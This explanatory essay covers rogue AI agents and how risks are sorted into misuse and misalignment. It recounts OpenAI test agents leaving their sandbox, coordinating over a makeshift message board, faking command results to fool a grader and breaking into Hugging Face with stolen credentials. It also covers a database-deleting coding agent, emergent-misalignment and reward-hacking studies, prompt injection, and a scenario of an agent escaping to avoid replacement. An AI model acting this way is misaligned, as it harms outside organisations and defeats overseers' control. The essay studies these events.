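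OpenAI says it had switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability. The agents worked in isolated environments without direct internet access, but they could fetch software from a shared repository. About 95% of the agents involved in the breach ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

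Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be exploited in the required way. In OpenAI's testing, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model.

### What the agents did

On 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task found it could leave messages for other agents in the software repository. Three hours after its first message, 53 agents had posted more than 1,100 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. Of the tasks they discussed, 93% were among the 198 that no model had solved.

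Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task without solving it. They could have submitted these flags and received a perfect score. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and wrongly believed that OpenAI had set up a grader to read their transcripts and check how they had obtained the flags, so they spent the following days trying to fool it.

This led them to Hugging Face in search of data that would reveal how the scoring worked. They found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed online, and on 11 July they entered the company's production systems. In under 13 hours they went from controlling part of one machine to having administrator-level access to several groups of machines. About 700 agents took part. They downloaded four private code repositories. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports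 that the only customer content they reached was five datasets apparently linked to hacking tests.

Many of the agents stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not determine. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. It disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried that the attack might have affected its data. Three days later, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were involved.

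### What the agents' reasoning reveals

METR and Redwood Research examined about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One justified continuing with the words "task impossible, peers doing it." Another refused to take part, and some limited what they did, but ethical concerns rarely changed the agents' behaviour. Between three and six agents considered alerting a person, but none did.

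Some agents volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing their tests but would help other agents learn about the scoring. One coordinating agent assigned "recruiters" to find agents that were nearly out of computing budget and persuade them to take these risks. Agents also faked some command results in their own transcripts, in about 7% of those examined. In the cases METR saw, they were trying to deceive the automated grader rather than people.

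METR's account has limits. The transcripts were too long for the three investigators to read in six days, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, and agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. The investigators found errors in its work and could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove confidential information from the report. The investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour.

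### Three explanations for the breach

| Explanation | Who supports it | Measures that follow from it |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment: training gave the models habits that nobody wanted | OpenAI, in its later analysis | Better rewards in training, audits of unreleased models, monitoring of models' reasoning |
| Negligent containment: OpenAI tested dangerous models in an insecure environment | California's attorney general and a legal non-profit, which have both sued | Secure test environments, closer monitoring, court orders and penalties |
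| A badly set task: the agents were trying to complete impossible tests | A Hugging Face employee who investigated the attack, and OpenAI in its first account | Removing impossible tasks, letting agents report that a task can't be done |

The evidence for misalignment comes from the research model's training. OpenAI reviewed past training runs and found that it had accidentally rewarded similar behaviour. For example, it had asked one agent to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent gained access to where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. In one training run that contributed to the model, agents probed systems outside their task more often as training went on. DeepMind calls this specification gaming, and it would explain why so many agents behaved the same way.

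The task explanation accounts for the agents' persistence. Fortune (2026) quotes Hugging Face's Adrien Carreira, who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping out what it could do. OpenAI had said that its models were acting "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem." But the agents' instructions ruled out what they did, so they were pursuing a passing score rather than the task as written. The agents that sacrificed their own results fit this explanation even less well. Removing impossible tasks would still help, although OpenAI says the size of training runs makes it difficult to ensure that every problem has a legitimate solution.

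The case for negligence rests on the warnings OpenAI received. Its agents began leaving one another messages in the repository during training in May, and by 26 May some had used it to reach the internet. On 27 June a security tool detected agents scanning the internal network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the repository, and responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the repository and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, one day before the agents got out again.

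OpenAI acknowledges that some of these signs could have led to an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports more bluntly that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. Although nobody had previously known about the vulnerabilities the agents escaped through, OpenAI was testing whether its models could exploit vulnerabilities, so it had good reason to expect them to try.

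The three explanations are compatible. Training made the agents inclined to look for shortcuts, impossible tasks gave them a reason to keep looking, and weak containment let them succeed. OpenAI's follow-up experiments suggest that measures aimed at any of these causes can help. Models were over 100 times less likely to compromise systems outside the test when run with the software and instructions OpenAI uses in its products. The company also estimates that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. Both results are OpenAI's own, and it calls the experiments preliminary.

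Containment is the most general of these measures, because the effect of a network barrier doesn't depend on why an agent tries to get out. It would also restrict an employee who deliberately told agents to attack another company, unless that employee could change the barrier. Better rewards in training would do little to stop such an employee.

METR wants companies to track incidents like this one and let independent researchers lead or review investigations into the worst of them, according to The Decoder. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, called the breach "a major warning shot" in a personal post on Planned Obsolescence.

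### The lawsuits against OpenAI

A public-interest law non-profit sued OpenAI in California on 29 September 2026. It argues that the company knew hundreds of agents were running out of control and failed to rein them in (Atkins, 2026, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*).

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a larger case on 16 November. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* reports that he called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to use a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state claims that OpenAI broke its unfair competition law, partly by making misleading statements about safety. It also claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, which under California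 law means something that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The state wants court-ordered changes, the surrender of any profits from unlawful conduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for every violation.

The complaint says OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, although it had publicly reported only 27 incidents. These were not necessarily successful attacks. According to the complaint, on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, an agent left its test environment and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI allegedly detected this within minutes, but the training run continued for another two hours until people stepped in. If that is accurate, OpenAI had improved its detection more than its ability to stop a run.

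OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had strengthened its safeguards and that the suit singles it out over a problem other major AI companies also face, according to NetNewsLedger's *California sues OpenAI over safeguards after AI agent hacked Hugging Face* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

The suit can succeed without settling whether the models were misaligned, because it concerns what the company did. The law can therefore address agents that nobody meant to launch. Although the threat of a lawsuit can't deter the agent, it can give the company that runs the agent a reason to contain it.

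### Similar incidents in other tests

Anthropic also disclosed, at the end of July 2026, that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. A misconfigured test points more directly to human error than an escape through an unknown vulnerability does, so containment failures may explain more of this case, although the models still carried out the break-ins.

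METR notes that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards, citing a UK AI Security Institute report on unsanctioned behaviour during cyber testing. Because this is not unique to OpenAI's research model, a single faulty training run is a less complete explanation.

### Harmless launches that turn harmful

Agents also cause unintended harm in ordinary use. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) collects 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. Of the 72 incidents with real-world harm, 62 had no attacker. In those 62, the agent carried out its task but missed an ordinary hazard.

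The study, known as ROGUE-AI, also tested whether the causes given in the reports were right. AI agents rebuilt 96 of the incidents offline, each with a matched control that lacked only the hazard the report blamed. The researchers then compared how often current models caused harm in the two versions:

*effect of the hazard* = *harm rate with the hazard* − *harm rate without it*

In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing without permission. According to the report, this happened because the agent's development work and the live website shared a database. In a replication, running the software's tests would erase live data, while in the control sessions the tests used a temporary database. Current models erased the live data in about half of the replication sessions and in none of the 15 control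 sessions.

The reported harm occurred in 89% of the 108 replications. Across all the replications, agents built on five models made the reported mistake in 18–33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% of sessions without it.

These results do not mean that misalignment causes more harm than malicious people do. An agent that acts on a database without knowing it is live has made what DeepMind calls a mistake, and it may have no unwanted goal. The figure of 62 out of 72 also doesn't account for severity, and it includes only incidents that became public. Companies and victims often describe accidents openly, whereas a criminal whose agent succeeds has good reason to keep quiet. AI models did most of the searching, labelling and building, although the researchers had other models and code check that work.

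The best remedies in the study gave the agent better information or limited what it could do. Requiring the user to confirm actions prevented all harm in the replications where the researchers tested it, as did tracking where data came from and where it went. A warning that named the hazard and its consequence reduced harm for all five models, to 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. With a note of the same length that didn't mention the hazard, harm stayed between 83% and 98%.

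A company that treats such an incident as misuse will look for a malicious customer or a hidden instruction and find neither. If it treats the incident as misalignment, it may retrain the model to have better goals when the agent only needed to know which database was live. In either case it could overlook the simplest fix, which is to keep the passwords for live systems out of the agent's reach.

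### Reports of scheming by users

Some agents in ordinary use seem to knowingly act against their users. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, searched the social network X for screenshots and shared transcripts of conversations with AI systems. They wanted evidence from outside laboratories because critics say that artificial laboratory set-ups can encourage models to misbehave.

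Researchers identified 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026 from more than 183,000 transcripts. They searched for posts that combined the names of AI systems with words related to scheming. They screened these posts, scored the remaining ones from 0 to 9 for the strength of the evidence, and counted those that scored at least 5 after removing duplicates. None of the incidents was catastrophic, but in some of them AI systems ignored direct instructions, got around safeguards or lied to users.

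Incidents per month rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold. This suggests that growing interest in the subject doesn't explain the whole increase. But growing use of agents might explain much of the rest, since more use creates more opportunities for misbehaviour.

The survey can't show how common scheming is, because people post unusual conversations rather than ordinary ones. Its count also covers milder "scheming-related" behaviour, such as openly disobeying an instruction. Screenshots are easier to fake than shared links, and they may leave out earlier instructions that would explain what the agent did. An incident that looks like misalignment could therefore be the result of a user's instructions.

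### Hijacked agents

An agent can also start with a legitimate task and then follow an attacker's instructions. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides these instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page or an email. The attacker intends the harm but is neither the agent's user nor its developer. If the attacker makes the agent spread and keep itself running, it becomes a human-launched rogue agent running on somebody else's account.

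Measures against malicious customers work badly when someone else hijacks an honest customer's agent. An identity check would confirm that the customer is honest, and suspending the account would stop the agent but also punish a victim. Auditing the model for bad goals could also miss the problem, because the harmful goal arrives from outside while the agent is working.

Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, describe a defence that can be used without knowing whether someone has hijacked the agent or it has strayed by itself. Before the agent starts, a separate language model reads the user's request and writes a policy listing the sequences of actions that the task allows. This model isn't given any web pages or emails, so an attacker can't use them to change the policy. A program then checks every action against the policy before the agent can take it.

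The policy can depend on what has already happened. Suppose a user asks an agent to refund the person who sent them money last week. A simple list of permitted tools would have to allow payments, and a hijacked agent could then pay anyone. Sapien can require the agent to read the transaction history first, then allow a payment only to a sender and for an amount listed in it.

The researchers assumed the worst case, in which the attacker fully controls the agent, and checked whether the policy would still permit the attack. The policy ruled out 93–95% of attacks in the AgentDojo tests. On Toolathlon, which has longer tasks, it ruled out 62–85%, about twice as many as a list of permitted tools did. Agents completed nearly as many normal tasks with the policy as without it.

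Sapien is useful against hijacking and misalignment, but it doesn't screen the user's request, so it would not stop a person who openly asks for something harmful. A simple split between misuse and misalignment would miss this combination. Sapien also works only if the agent can't bypass the program that checks its actions. That condition failed during the Hugging Face incident, when some of OpenAI's agents replaced part of the system that carried out their commands.

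That incident resembled hijacking in another way. Agents that found the message board received requests and assignments from other agents, which METR thinks they may have taken as instructions. OpenAI now plans to train agents to resist manipulation through unverified channels. A defence designed against human attackers could therefore also stop a misaligned agent from recruiting others.

### Narrow retraining that causes broad misalignment

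A person can unintentionally cause misalignment by retraining a model for a narrow purpose. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant inserted security flaws without telling the user. When asked a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time. It sometimes claimed that AI should enslave people. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

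The effect disappeared when the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was the same, so the model had apparently learned something from the deception as well as the flaws. In another experiment, they trained a model to misbehave only when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt, so tests without the trigger would have missed the problem.

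Later studies found that the effect is easy to produce. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained models on bad medical, financial and sports advice and got misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. They found the effect even in models with only half a billion parameters. But OpenAI researchers found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that a few hundred good examples were enough to restore a model's alignment.

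Ordinary training may have similar effects. In Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tests and then trained it on tasks where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat, and in 12% of trials it also tried to sabotage code for AI safety research. OpenAI's research model had also received rewards for cheating, but nobody has shown that this affected more than its tendency to find shortcuts.

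Most of these experiments measured models' answers to questions, and none showed a retrained model escaping and surviving on its own. But they do show that a person's intention is a poor guide to the risk. Someone who wants a model that writes flawed code may end up with one that is hostile in general, and a business could cause the same problem by choosing its training data carelessly.

Companies that let customers fine-tune hosted models can screen the training data and then retest the model, including on subjects unrelated to that data. A company concerned only with misuse may screen for obviously harmful examples and skip the retest, while one concerned only with misalignment may audit its own model thoroughly before release and never examine customers' versions. For open-weight models, only the person doing the fine-tuning can run these checks, and a malicious person has no reason to.

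### Misaligned agents that recruit people

DeepMind's example of a misaligned system that recruits a malicious accomplice has no close real-world equivalent yet. The Hugging Face incident, in which agents recruited other agents, came nearest when one agent found email credentials and considered asking a researcher for access to a private dataset. It asked for permission on the message board, another agent objected that this would be social engineering, and the first agent dropped the idea.

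A human accomplice could give the agent an identity or physical access, but would also make it vulnerable to measures that work only on people. Identity checks could expose the accomplice, a rule requiring two employees to approve access to model weights could block them, and the threat of prison might deter them from helping.

When a misaligned model has a human accomplice, the response has to deal with both. Investigators who treat the case as misuse might close it after arresting the accomplice, leaving the model free to find another. If they treat it as misalignment, they might withdraw the model but leave the accomplice with a stolen copy. The response also has to cover both the person and the model when a criminal launches an agent and the model then develops its own goals.

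### Grace's objection to the categories

The researcher Katja Grace argues that mixed cases are normal. In *Misalignment and misuse* (2020), she considers the common division of AI disasters into misuse (people wanted the bad outcome), misalignment (the AI wanted it) and accident (nobody in charge wanted it).

In her example, a business owner named Bob can buy an AI system that plans strategy and would make his company thrive. Bob suspects that if everyone buys such systems, the systems will control everything within a few hundred years. He buys one anyway, much as companies buy petrol vehicles despite worrying about the climate. Eventually the systems spend all resources on making certain businesses succeed, and the future is worthless to everyone else.

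This looks like misalignment because the outcome satisfies the AI systems' values, like misuse because Bob knowingly chose it, and like an accident by the lawmakers and developers who left the choice to him. Grace concludes that outcomes result from choices by several parties with different values, so attributing them to one party may make no sense. In her example, the disaster requires both Bob's choice and the systems' misalignment.

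Shah and colleagues at DeepMind in effect offer a practical reply to Grace, though they did not intend it as one. Their categories are meant for finding defences, not assigning blame, and a mixed case can draw on defences from both categories. Grace's own example supports this up to a point, because removing either cause prevents a disaster that needs two.

The reply is less convincing when the person involved isn't malicious. DeepMind's defences against misuse are designed to detect users who are trying to do harm, and Bob isn't. He would pass an identity check, a model would have no reason to refuse his requests, and a review of his account would show an ordinary business. OpenAI's staff also had no wish to attack anyone when they resumed testing on 7 July, so a search for bad actors would not have found them. A measure aimed only at the model's goals would not have changed their decision.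 Rules about when a company must stop a test, and who can overrule its staff, would have applied directly to it.

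## How the classification steers funding and research

Developers of frontier models have to decide in advance which dangers would justify stronger safeguards or a delayed release. They usually set this out in a safety framework, a public document that lists dangerous capabilities and the planned response to each. A danger with its own entry can get tests, staff and deadlines, while work on one that falls between two entries depends on someone at the company taking an interest.

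Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) puts one employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, in charge of carrying out the policy, "including the allocation of sufficient resources". The officer has no such duty for risks the policy leaves out. Other teams may still work on those risks, since Anthropic says the policy covers only the catastrophic risks it prioritises most.

### How replication lost its threshold

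The first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, made autonomous replication a trigger for ASL-3 safeguards. Version 2.0, in October 2024, replaced this trigger with a "checkpoint". If a model reached it, Anthropic would test the model further and prepare stronger safeguards sooner, but would not automatically have to apply them. The company explained that it had adopted the trigger while still developing a sense of the threats, and had since concluded that replication at the level it first had in mind did not require ASL-3.

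Air and colleagues point out that Version 3.0, in February 2026, dropped replication from the thresholds. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, has four thresholds.

| What the AI system could do | Who might cause the harm | Part of Anthropic's own plan |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Malicious users, or thieves who steal the weights | Classifiers, vetted access, bug bounties, security controls |
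| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons | Well-funded malicious teams | The same protections for more kinds of use, and advice to policymakers on early detection |
| Carry out sabotage in a high-stakes setting, such as an AI company | The AI system, whether or not someone directed it | Public reports on the system's abilities, its tendencies and how Anthropic monitors it |
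| Automate AI research, or dramatically speed it up | Users, thieves, employees or the AI system | Logs of all critical development work, alignment assessments, ambitious security research, outside review |

The third threshold comes closest to covering rogue agents. Regardless of an agent's origin, it applies to systems that could carry out sabotage if something directed them towards it "either deliberately or inadvertently". But it also requires that people rely heavily on the system, that the system has extensive access to sensitive assets, and that its sabotage could make a later global catastrophe substantially more likely. An agent that copied itself between rented servers and paid for them through fraud would not clearly qualify.

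In version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI similarly moved autonomous replication from the tracked categories, which can delay a release, to a research category.

In August 2026, OpenAI's tests indicated that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might reach the framework's critical level for hacking, which is a tracked category. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that the company paused internal work on Astra until it met stricter security controls. Under version 2 of the framework, a similar result for replication would not have required this, because replication is not a tracked category.

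The hacking threshold covers some cases of replication, because an agent that spreads by breaking into servers has to be good at hacking. It would not catch a model with modest hacking skills that spread by renting machines. OpenAI has since begun rewriting the framework, so the status of replication may change again. In November, Anthropic was also considering an update to its policy to preserve human control over the development of frontier models, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

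The documents don't support blaming these changes on the split between misuse and misalignment. Anthropic's stated reason was that replication at the level it had considered was not dangerous enough. Replication does seem hard to place in a scheme that sorts risks by origin, because criminals and misaligned models could both use it. DeepMind's approach has the same difficulty, since it would put a self-replicating agent under misuse or misalignment depending on how the agent started.

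The categories that companies choose can also spread into law. GovAI notes that company frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Legislators did not copy every omission, however. SB 53 and the EU's code of practice both include loss of control, even though neither company now has a release threshold for replication.

### A shared defence that lost half its purpose

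Weight security provides better evidence that categories affect safeguards. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a 2024 critique, notes that the original policy used the term "containment", which was meant to stop both models from copying themselves out and people from stealing the weights. The rewritten policy used only "security". The critique acknowledges that the original did not really require protection against self-exfiltration at ASL-3, so the change affected plans for later models more than current practice.

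In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the requirement further by excluding sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security has to withstand. It justified this one threat at a time:

- For chemical and biological weapons, the company was worried about large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It thought this more likely to happen through a widely shared jailbreak than through theft, and few employees would be capable of stealing a model.
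- For AI research, it was worried about AI systems sabotaging the company from within, which generally does not require stolen weights.

Each argument makes sense for the threat it addresses, but neither covers an employee who steals the weights to launch a single rogue agent, or a model that copies out its own weights. Weight security would help against both of these threats, but Anthropic did not use either one to set the standard.

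The gap narrowed in 2026, when Anthropic extended its security goals to insiders. Its August 2026 Risk Report lists weight security among the measures that limit harm from misalignment. In the same report, Anthropic also assesses "deliberately engineered misalignment", although a person would be behind it. So a company that sorts risks by origin can still assign a shared defence to both kinds of risk, as long as it documents both purposes.

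### From a label to a project

The 2026 version of Anthropic's policy requires a Frontier Safety Roadmap, with public goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* documents how one misuse goal became a finished project. In February 2026 the company set a goal of finding ways around its own classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined, with a deadline of 1 January 2027.

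Anthropic built an automated system for finding jailbreaks and compared its results with those of bounties that ran from April to September. It declared the goal complete on 6 October, almost three months early. The project had a clear adversary, a measurable target and a deadline, which are easier to define when defending against malicious users than when looking for a goal that a model may be hiding. The project covered only classifiers for chemical and biological weapons, so we can learn little from it about stopping someone who wants to run a rogue agent.

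Other goals cover both people and models. Anthropic wants to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour by insiders, whether employees or AI systems. It also planned "moonshot" research projects on security against the world's best-funded attackers, and reported in April that it had launched them (Anthropic, 2026).

Labels can also affect what outsiders notice. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that most coverage of the August Risk Report led with misalignment, because Anthropic had raised its estimate of that risk from "very low" to "low". The Next Web considered a misuse problem more serious, namely that Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons had not covered the contractors' chats for eleven months. Anyone who followed only the misalignment rating would have missed this problem.

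### Government institutes and grants

In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the new name reflected a focus on risks with security implications. Its examples were chemical weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, which all involve malicious people. It also announced a team to study criminal misuse.

The institute kept working on misalignment after it was renamed. It published the RepliBench tests two months later, and in July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a grant programme that began with £15 million. The renaming changed the institute's stated emphasis and came with a new team, but it is not evidence that misalignment research lost funding.

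In February 2025, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), one of the largest private funders of AI safety research, invited proposals for technical research in 21 areas. It expected to spend about $40 million. One area covered both jailbreaks and unintentional misalignment, so applicants in that area did not have to choose between studying a human adversary and an AI one.

These sums can't be used to work out how much money goes to each origin. The British programme funds alignment only, the Coefficient Giving call mixed the two, and neither sum includes what AI companies spend on their own safety staff and computing. A comparison would also need a rule for counting measures that address both origins. If a company counts weight security as misuse work, its misuse budget will look larger, although the same spending also makes it harder for a model to escape.

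### Staff moves and pauses in 2026

The incidents of 2026 show more directly how companies move resources. OpenAI and Anthropic both changed what their staff worked on, though not always because of an incident.

| When | Company | What it did | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | Moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped changes to its training environments for about a month | Exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences, and faulty training tasks were getting past its checks |
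| After the July incidents | Anthropic | Paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models, and paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks | Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems |
| August | OpenAI | Paused some training for two weeks, kept its largest planned training run on hold, and paused work on Astra | The Hugging Face breach, Astra's hacking ability, and a wider tightening of standards |
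| November | Anthropic | Moved over 100 more employees to safety projects, and delayed training its next model from November to January | A higher standard of safety, with no incident behind the decision |

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company began moving the 150 engineers in early April, months before it disclosed the July incidents. Fortune (2026) also gives the April date, but news reports such as Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) mention the engineers alongside the incidents, which could suggest that Anthropic moved them in response. The moves were temporary, and each team had to meet set conditions before returning to its previous work. Most had done so by early summer.

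The same caution applies to the later move. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had already transferred dozens of technical employees, mainly from its training and inference teams, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards before adding over 100 more. CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* quotes chief executive Dario Amodei as saying that no incident, or credible concern about one, had caused the delay in training. He said the company would extend the delay if safety and security had not improved enough by January.

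OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face breach included new monitoring. Classifiers flag suspicious activity and pass it to automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning, tools and actions. The system should alert staff within 30 minutes and, according to Fortune, pause the activity if they can't resolve the alert in that time. The monitoring requires about 20% extra computing, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). That is a large recurring expense for a measure that could detect either a misaligned agent or an employee using an agent to attack another company.

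A pause also changes what people work on. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said the company had to focus on bringing training runs up to the new requirements. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes her as saying that, until then, "people are unable to proceed with their workloads". Researchers who can't train models until the safeguards improve have a strong reason to help improve them.

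The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI says the team still exists, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*. Even if the report is right, OpenAI may not have reduced its total work on those risks, because the staff could have continued it elsewhere.

None of these figures gives a headcount for misuse or misalignment. Anthropic's transfers went to functions such as security and monitoring, most of which address both misuse and misalignment. OpenAI grouped its August changes under monitoring, alignment and security. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework* adds that the company devoted more computing power to understanding how its systems reason and act. That work is closer to misalignment research, but the article doesn't say how much computing power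 was added.

### When the label itself is in dispute

The explanation a company accepts for an incident affects what it investigates next. Anthropic sent Congress a letter about cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* relays a complaint from the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin that the letter described the break-ins as a consequence of misconfiguration "rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Anthropic later walked the letter back.

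Anthropic's August account cites both a failure of operational security and two alignment problems. The security failure was that someone had left internet access open in an outside company's test environment. The alignment problems were that the models may have interpreted evidence that they were on the real internet in a way that let them keep believing they were in a simulation, and that they were willing to do harm to solve a narrow task.

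To seal the test environments, Anthropic asked outside testers to disconnect hacking tests from the internet by default, check that every task is solvable, state clearly which targets are off limits, and stop any run that goes beyond those limits. Anthropic could have stopped there if misconfiguration had been the whole explanation.

It also suspected misalignment, so it examined how training might have produced the behaviour. To test this, researchers trained a model on 80 real training environments in which models had cheated or could have. In simulations based partly on the OpenAI and UK AISI incidents, the resulting model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. The same model before this training did not behave as badly, nor did several of Anthropic's public models.

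The experiment supports spending on better training environments. Anthropic found problems in over 10% of its environments during the April freeze, and it admits that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. But the simulations can't show that faulty environments caused the July break-ins, and Anthropic does not claim that cheating in training was the only cause.

### Arguments for and against sorting by origin

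The main argument for separate teams is that the two problems require different expertise. Researchers who study malicious users need to know how criminals buy stolen accounts and disguise their requests, while those who study misalignment need to understand how a reward can teach a model to cheat. Anthropic's jailbreak project and its experiment with faulty training environments have little in common, and putting both under a general "rogue agent" team might not have improved either.

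Separate categories also help a company avoid relying on the wrong evidence. Even if a classifier blocks every request for help making a weapon, that doesn't show that the model has good goals. If a company reported one overall safety score, strong results against malicious users could hide weak ones on misalignment, or the reverse.

The drawback is that no team may be responsible for a measure that helps against both kinds of rogue agent. A misuse team might assume that preventing self-exfiltration is the alignment team's job, while the alignment team might leave weight security to the people who guard against spies. Each team could also underestimate the value of a shared measure by counting only the harm in its own category. The 2024 change from "containment" to "security" is consistent with this concern, but it doesn't prove that having separate teams caused the change.

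Another problem with cutting running agents off from processors and money is that cloud companies, banks and governments would have to do most of the work. This could explain why the measure has no row of its own in Anthropic's thresholds, regardless of the categories the company uses. Cloud companies would not start checking their customers just because the classification changed.

Companies can reduce the ownership problem by organising safeguards by the stages of a model's life, as OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) does. Researchers contain models in isolated environments, the company tests alignment and monitors behaviour when its own staff use a model, and it protects against both misuse and misalignment after release. The people responsible for each stage can then consider anything that might go wrong there, whatever the cause. Measures that apply after an agent has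 left the company could still lack an owner.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the danger of misuse depends on safeguards and how developers test them, while the danger of losing control depends on careful training, the ability to look inside a model, and a willingness to hold it back. The legislation he proposes does not follow this division. Its five principles are risk assessments, testing and audits, independent evaluators inside companies, limits on AI systems improving themselves, and a slower pace at the frontier. Most of these could apply both to rogue agents launched by people and to agents that go rogue through misalignment.

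### Which kind of rogue agent is likely to come first

The case for separate budgets also depends on which threat is closer. Air and colleagues' comparison suggests that people will launch self-sustaining agents before a misaligned frontier model becomes one, because the model has to exfiltrate its weights and may need more hardware.

*AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (Ånestrand, 2025) describes a scenario in which events follow the same order. The first wave begins in mid-2026, after a company openly releases a capable model. Some people release agents on purpose, often with cryptocurrency to get started, and others deploy them with too few safeguards. By November 2026, about 100,000 of these agents exist. The first major escape by a misaligned frontier model comes in October 2027, when Agent-4 detects its developer's plan to replace it with a safer model.

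Ånestrand also estimates what the agents in the first wave would be doing:

| Objective | Share of rogue agents |
|---|---|
| Earning money | 70% |
| Cyberwarfare | 20% |
| Miscellaneous goals | 7% |
| Destruction | 3% |

This scenario is a forecast written as a story, and as far as anyone has reported, its dates were too early. Sourbut still described full escape as hypothetical in October 2026. The order of events could be right even if the dates are wrong. However, "human-launched" does not describe every early case in this scenario either, because the first wave includes agents that people deployed carelessly, and some destructive agents acquire their goals by accident while retraining themselves.

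The incidents of 2026 suggest a different order. Nobody had told the OpenAI and Anthropic agents to break into outside organisations, whereas GTG-1002's agents did most of the work themselves but people chose the targets and approved the important steps. If rogue deployments inside AI companies count, misalignment could come first, because an agent there may already have access to the weights and processors. The likely order therefore depends on where the agent runs. On rented or hacked servers, people can launch a rogue agent more easily than a misaligned agent can establish itself, but inside a developer's data centre a misaligned agent may need no human help.

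Which kind of rogue agent appears first matters for long-term investments. If people launch the first wave, governments may pay for ways to find and shut down agents on cloud servers, and these would still be useful if a misaligned model escaped later. Better refusal training would be less useful against that model. In Ånestrand's scenario, governments introduce strict identity checks after the first wave, but agents get past many of them by hacking, forging identities or paying people to help.

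### Choosing between three measures

An invented example can show how the best investment depends on the origin of the harm. Suppose that rogue agents would cause 100 units of harm in total, and that a share *s* of this comes from agents that people launch. A funder can afford one of three measures, which all cost the same:

- A misuse measure removes half of the harm from human-launched agents, or 50 × *s*.
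- Alignment research removes half of the harm from misaligned agents, or 50 × (1 − *s*).
- Denying compute and payment removes 30% of all the harm, or 30.

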